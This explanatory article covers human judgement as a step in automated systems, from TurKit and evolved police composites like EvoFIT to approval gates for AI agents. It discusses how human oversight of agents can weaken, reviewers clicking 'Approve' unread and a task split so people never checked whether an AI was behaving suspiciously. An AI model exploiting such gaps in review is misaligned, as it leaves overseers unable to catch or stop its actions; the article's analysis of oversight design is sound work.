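# Using human judgement as a step in an automated system

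## What it means for a program to call on a person

In human-based computation, a program gives some of its steps to people and uses their answers. For example, a program that catalogues photographs of the night sky sends one photograph to a volunteer, waits for the answer "spiral galaxy", records it in the catalogue and goes on to the next photograph. A programmer can write this step as a single line, in the same form as a line that computes a square root, and the rest of the program looks the same either way. The human step is the point where the program waits for, or takes in, a person's judgement.

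Since the 1980s, people have built programs that call on human judgement to breed pictures, reconstruct a suspect's face, label images and, more recently, stop AI agents (programs in which a language model picks its own next actions) from doing something risky without permission. These uses are similar as engineering, but they differ in how much control the person has, which matters when someone counts the human step as a safeguard.

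### A slow, paid and fallible function

Mechanical Turk, a web marketplace that Amazon opened in 2005, made the comparison with a function call nearly literal. Requesters post small tasks through a programming interface, and strangers do them for a few cents. *TurKit* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) presents a toolkit for writing programs that use the marketplace. Its opening example collects five suggestions for what to see in New York, showing each new worker the ideas so far, and then sorts the list. The program uses JavaScript's built-in sort, but whenever the sort has to compare two items, workers vote on which goes first.

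That substitution makes a program much slower and more expensive to run. Little and colleagues say a typical task costs 1 to 10 cents and takes 30 seconds to an hour. A simple sort of five items may compare all ten possible pairs, and a TurKit vote runs until one option has three votes, so each comparison takes three to five people. The sort therefore needs 30 to 50 answers, which cost between 30 cents and 5 dollars in total. It cannot choose its next comparison before it has the last result, so the votes run one after another. They take five minutes if every worker is quick, and ten hours or more if each vote takes an hour. A computer sorts five numbers in far less than a millisecond, at practically no cost.

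The delay also changes how the programmer writes the program. Over hours or days the machine may restart, or the code may hit a bug, and an ordinary program would then lose every answer it had paid for. In TurKit the programmer marks each expensive call with the word "once". The first time through, the program stores the answer in a database, and on later runs it reads the stored answer without paying again. If an answer has not arrived yet, the program deliberately stops, starts again from the top a while later, and runs quickly through the stored answers to the place where it left off. This works only if the program follows the same path every time, so it has to store its random choices as well.

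When a program stores a person's answer, it keeps one that the person might not give again. The square root of two is the same on every call, but a person who rates the same tune twice may give it a 6 and then a 4. *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers, treats this fluctuation as unavoidable. Different people also disagree with each other, and the program cannot determine from a single answer whether it reflects a mistake, an unusual taste or a badly worded question. People also get tired, and Takagi put the normal limit at 10 or 20 rounds for systems that show a person round after round of candidates to judge. People can also leave, and they need a reason to answer, such as money, curiosity or fun.

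*Human Computation*, a survey by Quinn and Bederson (2011), sets two conditions for human-based computation. The problem must be of a kind that computers might someday solve, and the computational system must direct the human's part. The second condition excludes ordinary computer use, where the person directs the program. It also separates human-based computation from crowdsourcing, which means giving a job to an open crowd, because a crowd can work without a program directing it. Human-based computation doesn't require a crowd either, since a program can call on just one person.

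The first condition fits galaxies very well and permissions less well. Software could produce the word "yes" when an agent proposes to delete a database, but part of the value of that "yes" is that someone responsible for the database gave it. Permissions still belong here because the program treats them like any other human step, by sending a question, pausing, and acting on the answer.

### Who proposes and who selects

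Much of the early work grew out of genetic algorithms, which search for a good solution by imitating breeding. *Evaluating a New Technique for Improving Eyewitness Identification* (Johnston, 1991) describes one named FacePrints that reconstructs a suspect's face. It keeps a population of 20 candidate faces, each encoded as a string of 35 ones and zeros, seven for each of five features. A witness gives every face a fitness score by rating its resemblance to the culprit from 1 to 9. Selection then draws 20 parents at random, in proportion to their scores. If the ratings add up to 80, a face rated 8 has a one-in-ten chance in each draw and is drawn twice on average, while a face rated 1 is drawn 0.25 times on average. Crossover builds a child by copying digits from one parent and switching to the other partway along, so the child may have one parent's eyes and the other's chin. Mutation flips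 an occasional digit. The children replace the old population, the witness rates them, and the cycle repeats.

A genetic algorithm scores candidates with a fitness function, which is ordinarily a formula. For testing, Johnston wrote a formula that simulated a witness by scoring each face on its distance from the culprit's face in the database, and used it over hundreds of runs. That formula works only when the culprit's face is already on file. A real witness has the face in memory, and people recognise faces much better than they describe them, so the witness scores the candidates instead. This arrangement is known as interactive evolutionary computation. Using a person makes the search much smaller. The 35 digits allow more than 34 billion faces, but Johnston thought that about 400 ratings, or an hour's work, was the most one could reasonably expect from a witness.

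A person could also take over tasks in this cycle other than scoring. In 2000 Alexander Kosorukoff, a researcher at the University of Illinois, classified the possible arrangements by whether a person or a computer does each of two tasks, proposing candidates and selecting among them.

| | A program selects | A person selects |
|---|---|---|
| A program proposes | Genetic algorithm: FacePrints with its simulated witness | Interactive genetic algorithm: FacePrints with a real witness |
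| A person proposes | Computerised test: a website accepts or rejects a visitor's reading of distorted letters | Human-based genetic algorithm: Free Knowledge Exchange, a website of 1998 where users wrote, combined and judged solutions to problems |

In the bottom right cell, people do all the creative work, while the program only keeps the population and decides who sees what. People were needed because, as Cheng and Kosorukoff (2004) point out in *Interactive One-Max Problem*, nobody then knew how to make a computer recombine two pieces of text into a sensible third. Language models now do this routinely, so a designer who chooses this arrangement today needs another reason.

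Cheng and Kosorukoff also measured whether letting people propose solutions helps when a program can already do this well. Ten people tried to reach white from 16 colours on a screen, first by only picking the ones they liked, then by picking and also adjusting colours with sliders. In the version that replaces the whole population each round, picking alone took 27 rounds on average, and picking with adjusting took 11. Rounds with sliders took longer, 9.2 seconds against 5.5, so total time fell less sharply, from 148 seconds to 104. This is thin evidence, and some of the gain may be practice, since every participant did the picking-only version first. The sliders were deliberately weak, because more natural controls, such as mixing two colours, could have let people finish in a round or two and ruined the comparison. This suggests that a designer who cares about speed should offer such controls.

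### Scoring, classifying and permitting

Kosorukoff's table describes who does what in a search. Someone building a system will often find it more useful to look at what the program does with the person's answer, which is usually one of three things.

When a person steers a search by scoring candidates, no single score decides much, because the program pools it with many others and the person can score again in the next round. Takagi cites simulations in which scoring fluctuations measured in real people had little effect on where the search ended up. A steady bias matters more, since it pushes every round the same way.

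When a person classifies an item for a program, the program treats the label as a fact. The label goes into a catalogue or a training set, and a wrong label stays there until somebody compares it with other answers. The usual safeguard is to collect several answers per item, as the astronomy project Galaxy Zoo does with its volunteers.

Permitting an action differs from giving a score or a label. Usually one person answers once, and the program then sends the email, makes the payment or deletes the files. There may be no later answers or second opinions to offset a mistake. The answer is also the shortest of the three, often a single click, and a log of clicks does not show whether the person thought before clicking. Methods that work well for scores and labels therefore may not work for permissions.

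### From Biomorphs to AI agents

The history usually starts with Biomorphs, the program that the biologist Richard Dawkins wrote to accompany *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* recalls how the program drew a branching figure, shaped by nine numerical genes, in the middle of the screen with mutated offspring around it. The user clicked on one offspring, which moved to the centre and produced offspring of its own. Insects and flowers appeared after enough clicks. Dawkins wanted to demonstrate what cumulative selection can do, but others saw a design tool. *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (Sims, 1991) bred images from mathematical expressions that could grow longer as they mutated, and let a person judge them because nobody had a formula for whether a picture looks good. In the same month, *Tracking a Criminal Suspect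 Through Face-Space with a Genetic Algorithm* (Caldwell and Johnston, 1991) applied the idea to faces. Later systems include Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, and EvoFIT, which evolves faces for police work. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes a 1993 installation that didn't even need a mouse. Visitors set the fitness of the pictures by where they chose to stand, and didn't have to understand the mathematics.

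In *Verification of a human in the loop* (1996), the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed that a web service give each visitor a problem that people find easy but the best programs often fail, and serve only those who pass. The program uses the answer as evidence that the visitor is a person.

The ESP game, which went online in August 2003, collected useful image labels from players who were not trying to provide them. As von Ahn and Dabbish describe in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, a server pairs two strangers who cannot communicate and shows both the same image. Each types guesses at what the other is typing, and as soon as both have entered the same word, they score points and get a new image. Because the image is all they have in common, the word they agree on nearly always describes it. That word then becomes taboo for later pairs who see the image, so they have to find another.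 In Kosorukoff's terms, the players propose labels and the program selects them by checking whether the two players' words match.

In four months, 13,630 people playing the ESP Game produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 images. Pairs of players averaged 3.89 labels a minute. At that rate, 5,000 people playing around the clock would produce about 14 million labels a day, enough to put one label on each of the 425 million images then in Google's index within 31 days. Fifteen raters looked at 20 images with six labels each and, on average, would have used 5.1 of the six to describe the image to someone who could not see it. But a correct label may still add very little. Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic observed in *Rethinking the ESP Game* that players do best with obvious words, which a language model can often deduce from the labels an image already has.

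Mechanical Turk gave people small payments instead of fun and opened the method to any task a requester could fit on a web page. AI agents are the newest programs to call on people. An agent that edits code or handles someone's email can stop at an approval gate, where it must wait until a person or an automated check permits the action.

### In the loop and on the loop

A person is "in the loop" when the process cannot pass a certain point without that person's answer, and "on the loop" when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can step in. Both phrases are common in writing about such systems, but they are used loosely. In Naor's title, for example, "in the loop" means little more than that a person is making the request.

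A practical way to tell whether a person is in the loop or on the loop is to check whether the work stops when they are away. It stops if they are in the loop, but if they are on the loop it continues, and so do any mistakes.

Speed often determines whether a person can approve each of an agent's actions or only monitor them. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. Reviewing everything would take two and a half hours for every hour of the agent's work, so the reviewer would either delay the agent or start approving actions without reading them. The designer will probably require approval for a few kinds of action and leave the rest to someone on the loop, which helps only if that person can notice trouble and stop the agent before the damage is done.

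Describing a person as "in the loop" or "on the loop" does not specify how much power they have. A volunteer who labels galaxies is in the loop, but has no say in what the astronomers do with the label and cannot halt the project. Oversight of an AI system means that people can understand, correct and stop it, and have the authority to do so. A supervisor on the loop who has a clear view of the agent's work and a working stop button may have more oversight than a reviewer in the loop who sees one line of text and an "Approve" button.

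## Deciding whether a step needs a person, and what to ask

A human step takes time and money, so a designer should first rule out faster or cheaper ways of getting the same answer. The designer can ask five questions in order: can anyone write the goal as a formula, can a model already do the job, how serious is an error, does a person do better, and can the process wait for a person to answer?

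### Formulas and models

If a formula captures the goal, a program can score thousands of candidates a second and will always give the same candidate the same score. As Takagi explains, an industrial robot arm should take the shortest, fastest or most economical path, which a program can calculate. But an arm that works beside a person should also avoid frightening them. Nobody had a formula for that, so researchers had people judge the movements.

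Sometimes a formula covers most of the goal and a person supplies the rest. Takagi describes a program that draws up nurses' schedules by formula and shows the result to the head nurse. If the head nurse finds something unacceptable, the objection becomes a new constraint in the formula and the program searches again, so the head nurse doesn't have to score every schedule.

If no formula can do the step, a model might be able to. The designer should test the model on items with known answers, and test again when a better model comes out, since the earlier result may no longer hold. The test gives an error rate, which is rarely zero.

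### What an error costs

Suppose a model gets 8% of items wrong, while a person gets 3% wrong and charges $0.10 an item. If each error costs *c* dollars and the model costs almost nothing to run, the expected cost per item is 0.08*c* for the model and 0.03*c* + 0.10 for the person. The two are equal when *c* is $2, so asking a person about every item pays only if an error costs more than that. For 10,000 items, the totals are:

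| Cost of one error | Model: 800 errors | Person: 300 errors plus $1,000 in fees |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $400 | $1,150 |
| $2 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| $10 | $8,000 | $4,000 |

The break-even cost is the person's fee divided by the difference between the two error rates. If a better model gets 4% wrong, the difference shrinks from five points to one, and the break-even cost rises from $2 to $10. If the model matches the person's 3%, paying the person never reduces the total cost.

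Asking experts raises the threshold much further. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, valued the time of lawyers from large firms at $1,000 an hour and that of other lawyers at $125. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to decide which of two documents was better, so one answer costs $32 from a large-firm lawyer or $4 from another lawyer. With the same five-point difference in error rates, an error would have to cost more than $640 to justify asking a large-firm lawyer, or more than $80 to justify asking another lawyer.

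This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A spam filter that hides a job offer does more harm than one that lets an advertisement through, so a designer may need to count the two kinds of error separately. The calculation also compares asking a person about every item with asking about none, but asking only about the doubtful items may be better than either.

### Whether a person does better

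The designer has to measure the person's error rate too. On 200 test items, error rates of 8% and 3% would produce about 16 and 6 errors, a gap that chance alone would seldom create. On 50 items, the expected counts are 4 and 1.5, too close to show which error rate is lower. The test should also use the same setup as the program, because people who see a model's answer first often do worse than the model would alone.

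Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On this measure, the combinations averaged 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

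The combination lost by 0.27 on tasks where people chose among fixed options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something. Only 34 results came from creation tasks, too few to show that the gain is real, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Scores, labels and permissions are all choices among fixed options, so the 0.27 loss is the figure that applies to most human steps.

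Who was better to begin with mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 where people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, an AI with 73% accuracy advised people on two tasks. When classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with advice, so the AI would have done better without them. People who are weaker at a task may also be worse at knowing when to overrule the AI, and in over 95% of the systems the person made the final decision.

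Newer evidence mostly confirms the average loss. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that the loss might be disappearing. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and still found a loss. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, combinations of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. They lost to the better of the two working alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. This second comparison rests on only 171 results, because most of the experiments never measured the AI alone. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

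There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who made stock decisions after seeing a language model's recommendation did about 10% better than the better of the two alone. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions alone and then in conversation with a model. They got 55.5% right alone, about 24 percentage points more with GPT-4o, and about 16 more with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. They improved even on questions the model could not solve by itself. Both models are much less capable than current ones.

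Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to an older experiment in which people received the AI's advice and explanations but could not reply. On every question the AI got wrong, they did worse than people who had no advice. A reviewer who sees a suggested answer above an "Approve" button is closer to this second situation.

The possible gain also depends on whether people and models make different mistakes. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini and to members of the public. The model got 68.9% right, and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of questions, so even a perfect choice between the two answers could add at most 8.9 points to the model's score. Choosing based on each side's confidence added 0.4 points. The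 gain might have been larger with experts instead of members of the public.

In medicine, the mistakes seem to differ more. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled separate diagnoses from people and AI systems on more than 2,100 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than people or AI systems alone. This is a reason to collect the person's answer before showing them the model's, and to have the program combine the two.

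If the law requires a responsible person to make the decision, the AI cannot act alone, however accurate it is. The useful comparison is then between the person's decisions with the AI's help and their decisions without it.

### Whether the process can wait

A program that catalogues photographs can send 10,000 of them to people at once and record the answers as they arrive. At 30 seconds per photograph, this is about 83 hours of work, which ten people can finish in a little over eight hours. A program that decides whether to block a card payment has only a few seconds, and few organisations can keep someone ready to answer that fast.

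The designer can add the cost of delay to the person's fee. If waiting costs $0.40 an item on top of the $0.10 fee, the break-even cost of an error in the earlier example rises from $2 to $10. When the process cannot wait, the program can act first and have a person check afterwards, but only if someone can still undo the action.

### Ratings, favourites and comparisons

If a step needs a person, the form of the question affects how much information the program gets, how quickly the person tires and which mistakes are likely.

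| Form of question | What it yields | Effort | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 1 to 100 | A score that looks precise | High | People can't tell neighbouring scores apart |
| Rating, 1 to 5 | A rough score, with many ties | Moderate | People use the scale differently |
| Favourites from a grid | A few winners | Low | Near misses and failures look the same |
| Comparing two | An order, without distances | Low per question, but many questions | One of two bad items still wins |
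| Category | A label the program can act on | Low for clear cases | Unusual items end up in the nearest category |
| Tree of simple questions | A detailed description | Low per question, but several questions | One early mistake spoils the later answers |

Takagi gives the example of deciding whether a candidate deserves 62 points or 63, which is tiring and means very little. In tests, scales with five or seven levels were significantly less tiring. They also give a search less information, but in simulations this did noticeable harm only after tens or hundreds of rounds, by which time people have normally stopped.

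A coarse scale still doesn't make scores comparable. One person's 4 may be another person's 3, and people tend to judge a candidate against the others in the same round, so the meaning of a 4 can change during a search.

Picking favourites is a form of rating with two levels. It is less tiring than scoring every candidate, but Takagi notes that the search works less well because the program gets no information about the differences among the rest. Some programs therefore estimate a score for each unchosen candidate from its similarity to the chosen ones. A grid works well for pictures, which people can take in at a glance. Tunes are harder to compare because the user has to play them one at a time and remember them.

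Comparing two items avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, five for each of three types of painting. Their agreement, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when they compared pairs and 0.697 when they rated paintings from 1 to 5. However, a comparison doesn't show how large the difference is. It can also change what people pay attention to. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) found that ratings and rankings of the same two texts sometimes contradict each other.

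Yang and colleagues found a much larger advantage for comparisons. They had 51 lawyers judge documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Comparing pairs gave an order with an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, where 1 is a perfect match. Scoring each document against a list of criteria gave 0.150 and took a median of 4.73 minutes, compared with 1.92 for comparisons. But the better documents were usually longer, and about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them was associated with length. The lawyers may have been rewarding length itself, or the extra detail that good legal work often needs. Scoring against criteria also shows where a document falls short, which a preference alone does not.

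Comparing items is not always faster than rating them. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people found comparing more natural than rating from 1 to 5, but it didn't save them significant time. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three pairs for three documents to 190 for 20. At the lawyers' speed, comparing all 190 pairs would take about six hours, while scoring the 20 documents one by one would take just over an hour and a half.

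A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons. Each comparison eliminates one candidate, so finding the winner among *n* takes *n* − 1 comparisons. For 20 documents, that is 19 comparisons, or about 36 minutes of work. Takagi warns that only the winner's rank is reliable, because the second-best candidate may meet the best in the first round and be eliminated at the same time as the worst. If people make mistakes, the best candidate may not win either. The best of eight candidates has to win three rounds, and with a 90% chance in each, it wins the tournament only 73% of the time.

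Another option is to show four items and ask for the best and the worst. These two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs, all but the middle two (*WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity*, 2017). *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that this method gave more reliable results than a rating scale for the same number of answers.

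A program can also combine ratings and comparisons. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, suggest starting with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to find the promising candidates, then comparing those with each other. This avoids asking people to compare the two worst candidates. Comparisons only rank the candidates, so the program still needs a rating if it also has to check whether the winner is good enough to use.

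### Categories and trees of simple questions

Asking for a category is the natural choice when the program will handle each kind of item differently. But the person can only choose from the categories offered. If the choices are "spiral" and "elliptical", a photograph of a satellite trail will get one of those labels unless the designer adds "something else" and "can't tell".

When there are many categories, a tree of simple questions saves people from learning them all. Someone classifying galaxies might first decide whether a galaxy looks smooth, and look for spiral arms only if it doesn't. Each question is easy, but the mistakes add up. If people answer each of three questions correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they get all three right only 86% of the time.

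A tree can also leave out the question that matters. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini break difficult questions into smaller ones and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. These figures are rough, since the test had only 122 questions across eight datasets. On tasks about detecting deception, accuracy didn't improve. The model had split the conversations by topic, so people answered questions about gardening advice and were never asked whether the AI giving it was behaving suspiciously.

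## Using people as the fitness function of a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm that scores candidates with a formula can evaluate hundreds of thousands of them overnight. When a person does the scoring, the search has to succeed within a few hundred evaluations, and most design choices in interactive evolutionary computation follow from that limit.

### One generation by hand

Suppose a potter wants ideas for a vase. A program describes each vase by its height, greatest width and neck width in centimetres. These three numbers are the vase's genome. The program generates six genomes at random and draws the vases side by side. The potter clicks on the ones they like, then on the best of those.

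| Vase | Height | Width | Neck | Potter's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 4 | Liked |
| B | 12 | 18 | 9 | |
| C | 24 | 14 | 3 | Best |
| D | 18 | 8 | 8 | |
| E | 27 | 20 | 12 | Liked |
| F | 15 | 12 | 5 | |

The program now builds the next six vases. It copies C unchanged, so that the best vase so far can't get lost, and breeds five children from A, C and E. As the favourite, C gets about twice as many chances to be a parent as A or E. For each of a child's three numbers, a coin toss decides which parent supplies it. Each number then has a one-in-ten chance of mutating, which means being replaced by a random one. The five children have 15 numbers between them, so one or two will usually change, and in this example one does.

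| New vase | Parents | Height | Width | Neck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, copied | 24 | 14 | 3 |
| 2 | C and A | 24 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | C and A | 30 | 14 | 3 |
| 4 | C and A | 24 | 14 | 4 |
| 5 | C and E | 27 | 14 | 3 |
| 6 | C and E | 18 (mutated from 24) | 20 | 3 |

The average height has risen from 21 cm to 24.5 cm, although the potter never asked for taller vases and may not have noticed preferring them. The example also shows that a small population can lose a trait by chance. The potter liked E, perhaps for its wide neck, but both coin tosses for the neck went to C, which happens one time in four. Every neck is now 3 or 4 cm wide, and only a mutation can bring back a wide one.

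The potter keeps clicking and the program keeps breeding until a vase is good enough, the potter is tired, or the screens stop looking different from each other. The genome can also be a formula instead of a fixed list of numbers. In SBART, a program Takagi describes, the formula sets the colour of each pixel, much as in Sims's pictures.

### What fits into fifteen minutes

SBART shows 20 pictures at a time, so a person sees 300 over 15 generations, which takes 15 minutes at three seconds each. Listening to 300 eight-second tunes would take 40 minutes. A search that scores candidates with a formula might run 1,000 generations of 200 candidates each, and a person would need about 167 hours to judge that many at three seconds each.

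Fifteen generations is in the middle of the 10 to 20 that Takagi gives as the usual limit. Screen size also limits how many pictures each generation can have, and the listener's memory limits how many tunes. Seventeen years after Takagi's survey, Pei and Takagi still called user fatigue the field's main problem in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018). One remedy is to train a model to predict the user's scores, so that the user sees only the promising candidates.

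Viewing a few hundred candidates can be enough because the user doesn't need one exact result. Takagi describes the optimum as an area rather than a point, since candidates that a person can't tell apart are equally good. Suppose each of the vase's three numbers can take 25 values, 1 cm apart, and the potter would be happy with any vase within 2 cm of the ideal on all three. Five of the 25 values are then acceptable for each number, so one vase in 125 is good enough, and the potter could probably find one among 300 random vases without any breeding. With ten numbers instead of three, only about one vase in ten million is good enough. A few hundred random vases would almost certainly not include one, so the search depends on selection.

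Inconsistent choices do less harm than one might expect. Suppose half the candidates on a screen are good, and a careless user clicks on 80% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones. Good candidates then make up 80% of the parents. If children resemble their parents, clicking at the same rates in the next round raises that share to 94%. The mistakes delay the user by a round or two, which fits the simulations mentioned earlier, where the fluctuations of real people's scores had little effect. But Pei and Takagi warn that some search methods are much more sensitive to such noise than others. Copying the favourite unchanged is also risky, because one wrong click gives a poor candidate double weight.

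Pei and Takagi also see an advantage in people's habit of judging each candidate against the others on the screen, though it looks like a flaw. Judging afresh on every screen keeps the differences between scores large. On a fixed scale from 1 to 9, everything would score 8 or 9 late in a search. If breeding chances were proportional to scores, the best candidate would then have only a slight edge over the rest, and progress would nearly stop.

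Whether the method is worth the time depends on the user's experience. Takagi describes an experiment in which people lit a computer-generated figure of a woman to give a particular impression, using three lights with adjustable position and brightness. Using the genetic algorithm helped people with little or no experience. It gave experienced designers no significant benefit, because they knew what they wanted and could set the lights directly.

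### How a witness breeds a face

This method is hard to use with a crime witness. The police need one particular face, so very few of the faces the algorithm could produce are close enough, and no one can take over from a tired witness, because no one else remembers the face.

FacePrints, the 1991 system, gave each nose in its library a code number, so a mutation swapped one nose for another that might look nothing like it. EvoFIT, which the psychologist Charlie Frowd began developing in 1998 at the University of Stirling, encodes the whole face instead. Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004) describe in *EvoFIT* how they marked 240 points on photographs of 72 young white men and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main patterns of difference within a set of items. One pattern might make a face longer and thinner. A new face is the average face plus some amount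 of each pattern. These amounts, 71 of them for a set of 72 photographs, are the genome, so a small change to one of them changes the face only slightly.

Rating every face took witnesses too long, so in EvoFIT they picked about six faces out of 18 and named the best. Frowd and colleagues chose the other settings by simulating the witness with a program that picked the faces closest to the target, pixel by pixel. In the simulation, population sizes from 10 to 32 worked equally well, because smaller populations could make up for their size by running for more generations. Frowd and colleagues settled on 18 because that many faces fit comfortably on a monitor. However, the simulated witness was a rough substitute for a real one, because pixel differences had a correlation of only −0.31 with people's ratings of likeness.

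A later version, which Frowd, Bruce and colleagues describe in *Evolving the memory of a criminal's face*, works like this:

1. An interviewer helps the witness recall the face and choose a hairstyle. The program then blurs the hair, ears and neck, so that the witness attends to the middle of the face.
2. The witness looks at 72 face shapes, on four screens of 18, and picks about six.
3. The witness does the same with 72 textures, meaning the colouring of the skin, eyes, brows and mouth.
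4. The witness picks the best combination of shape and texture.
5. The program breeds new shapes and textures by the method in the vase example, including the one-in-ten mutation, the copied favourite and its double chance of being a parent.
6. After about three generations, the witness chooses the final face and adjusts it with sliders for qualities such as age or masculinity.

A witness views three generations of 144 images, or 432 in total, which is close to the 400 ratings Johnston thought a witness could manage. The session takes about an hour. Witnesses can also move or resize a feature by hand during the search. The program writes the change back into the genome, so later generations inherit it.

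### The test that EvoFIT lost

In the first 2004 experiment, 60 people each studied a celebrity's photograph for a minute, described the face and then built it from memory. Half used EvoFIT, which Frowd operated himself, and half used E-FIT, an established system in which the witness assembles separate eyes, noses and mouths. Another 36 people then tried to name the faces. Adjusted for celebrities they didn't know, their naming rates were 10% for the EvoFIT faces and 17% for the E-FIT faces.

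The developers blamed the targets' age. The celebrities were 47 on average, but EvoFIT had learned only from young men's faces, and people judged the faces it produced to be about 32. This is plausible, since a search can't find a face that its encoding can't produce. In a second experiment, with younger celebrities, people named 25% of the faces. But the people who built those faces had the photograph in front of them, so the result doesn't show that a witness could find a likeness from memory, only that EvoFIT could produce one. Two more experiments used young targets and more realistic conditions. People named few of the faces from any system, but EvoFIT did significantly better than the other systems.

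A narrower encoding can also make the search easier. In *Evolving the memory of a criminal's face*, 24 people watched a short video of a university employee and built the face the next day. For half of them, the program used a standard set of 72 faces of about the right age, and for the others it used the 72 faces that best matched a few distinctive features they remembered, such as a large nose. Colleagues of the employees named 35% of the faces built from the standard set and 54% of those built from the tailored sets. Only six employees served as targets, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

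Most of EvoFIT's later progress came from changing what the witness sees and does, while the breeding stayed much the same. *'Co-evolving' a new way to catch criminals* (Frowd, Skelton and colleagues, 2025) reports that people familiar with the target at first recognised only about 5% of the faces. Blurring the hair and ears and adding the sliders raised this to about 25%. Hiding the hair and ears until the end, together with a simpler interview, raised it to 45%.

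### From the laboratory to the police

*A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques* (Frowd, Erickson and colleagues, 2015) combined 23 studies with 1,069 participants and 6,464 attempts to name a face. It concluded that EvoFIT's faces were more than four times as identifiable as those from artists' sketches or from systems such as E-FIT. The figure comes from a logistic regression, which compares odds. If people name 10% of the faces from one system, four times the odds means they name about 31% from the other, not 40%.

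The comparison is also mostly indirect, because only one of the 23 studies tested EvoFIT against a feature-based system. The rest of the evidence comes from comparing faces made in different studies, with statistical corrections for differences such as the delay before the witness built the face. The analysis left out EvoFIT's prototypes from before about 2006, which excluded the test that EvoFIT lost. All the data came from four universities where the developers and their collaborators worked. However, the analysis included seven unpublished studies, which reduces the risk of counting only successes.

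Police forces then tried the system on real cases. In Lancashire, 20% of the faces led directly to a suspect, and a trial in Derbyshire found a similar rate of arrest. Humberside Police used a newer version in 35 investigations in 2010. It led to 21 suspects being identified, a rate of 60%, and to six convictions, as Frowd, Pitchford and colleagues (2012) report in *Catching Even More Offenders with EvoFIT Facial Composites*. They put the success rate at four times that of the force's previous system. With only 35 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% runs from about 44% to 74%.

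A larger trial of the same kind would narrow that margin, but it still wouldn't assign cases to EvoFIT at random, which is the bigger problem. Officers may have asked for EvoFIT when the witness had a good view or the offender probably lived nearby, and the force may have improved in other ways since it used the old system. The trial also can't show how many of the 21 suspects the police would have found anyway. Some of those suspects may have been innocent. Fifteen of the 21 identifications hadn't led to a conviction, and the totals don't distinguish innocent people from guilty ones against whom the evidence was weak. A better trial would choose at random which system the witness uses in each suitable case, and then count the suspects whom independent evidence, such as DNA, confirms.

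Police use of EvoFIT is well documented, but the totals for suspects and convictions are extrapolated from field trials. In *EvoFIT facial composite images*, Frowd, Mullen and colleagues report 2,440 uses between September 2013 and March 2019, based on figures from the officers who operate it. In *Helping Police to Identify Offenders of Serious Crime using EvoFIT Facial Composites*, the University of Central Lancashire applied Humberside's 60% identification rate to 2,802 uses up to December 2019, which gave 1,681 suspects. It then applied Humberside's 29% conviction rate to those suspects, which gave 488 convictions. The developers' 2025 estimate of 5,000 identifications and 1,500 convictions in over 8,500 investigations also relies on rates from the field trials. At Lancashire's 20% identification rate, 8,500 investigations would have produced 1,700 identifications. Lancashire's trial used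 an older version of EvoFIT, but the difference shows how much the estimates depend on Humberside's 35 cases.

The project had earned £343,000 by then, mostly from software licences, so its developers have a financial interest in the results. Vredeveldt and Tredoux (2022), in *Composite communication*, note that developers have run almost all the evaluations of such systems. Tredoux helped to develop a rival system. The paper concludes that the police still lack evidence-based guidance on whether and how to use composites. In some of the studies it reviews, verbal descriptions led to better identification than composites did. One of these studies tested a system that breeds faces much as EvoFIT does.

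A mistake can do severe harm. Kirk Bloodsworth, an American veteran, became a murder suspect because he resembled a published composite, and spent nine years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. EvoFIT did not produce that composite, but any system that gives the public a face to look for carries the same risk. Vredeveldt and Tredoux cite a meta-analysis that found no significant overall effect of making a composite on later line-up choices, despite the concern that looking at hundreds of similar faces could spoil the witness's memory.

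### Spreading the work over thousands of listeners

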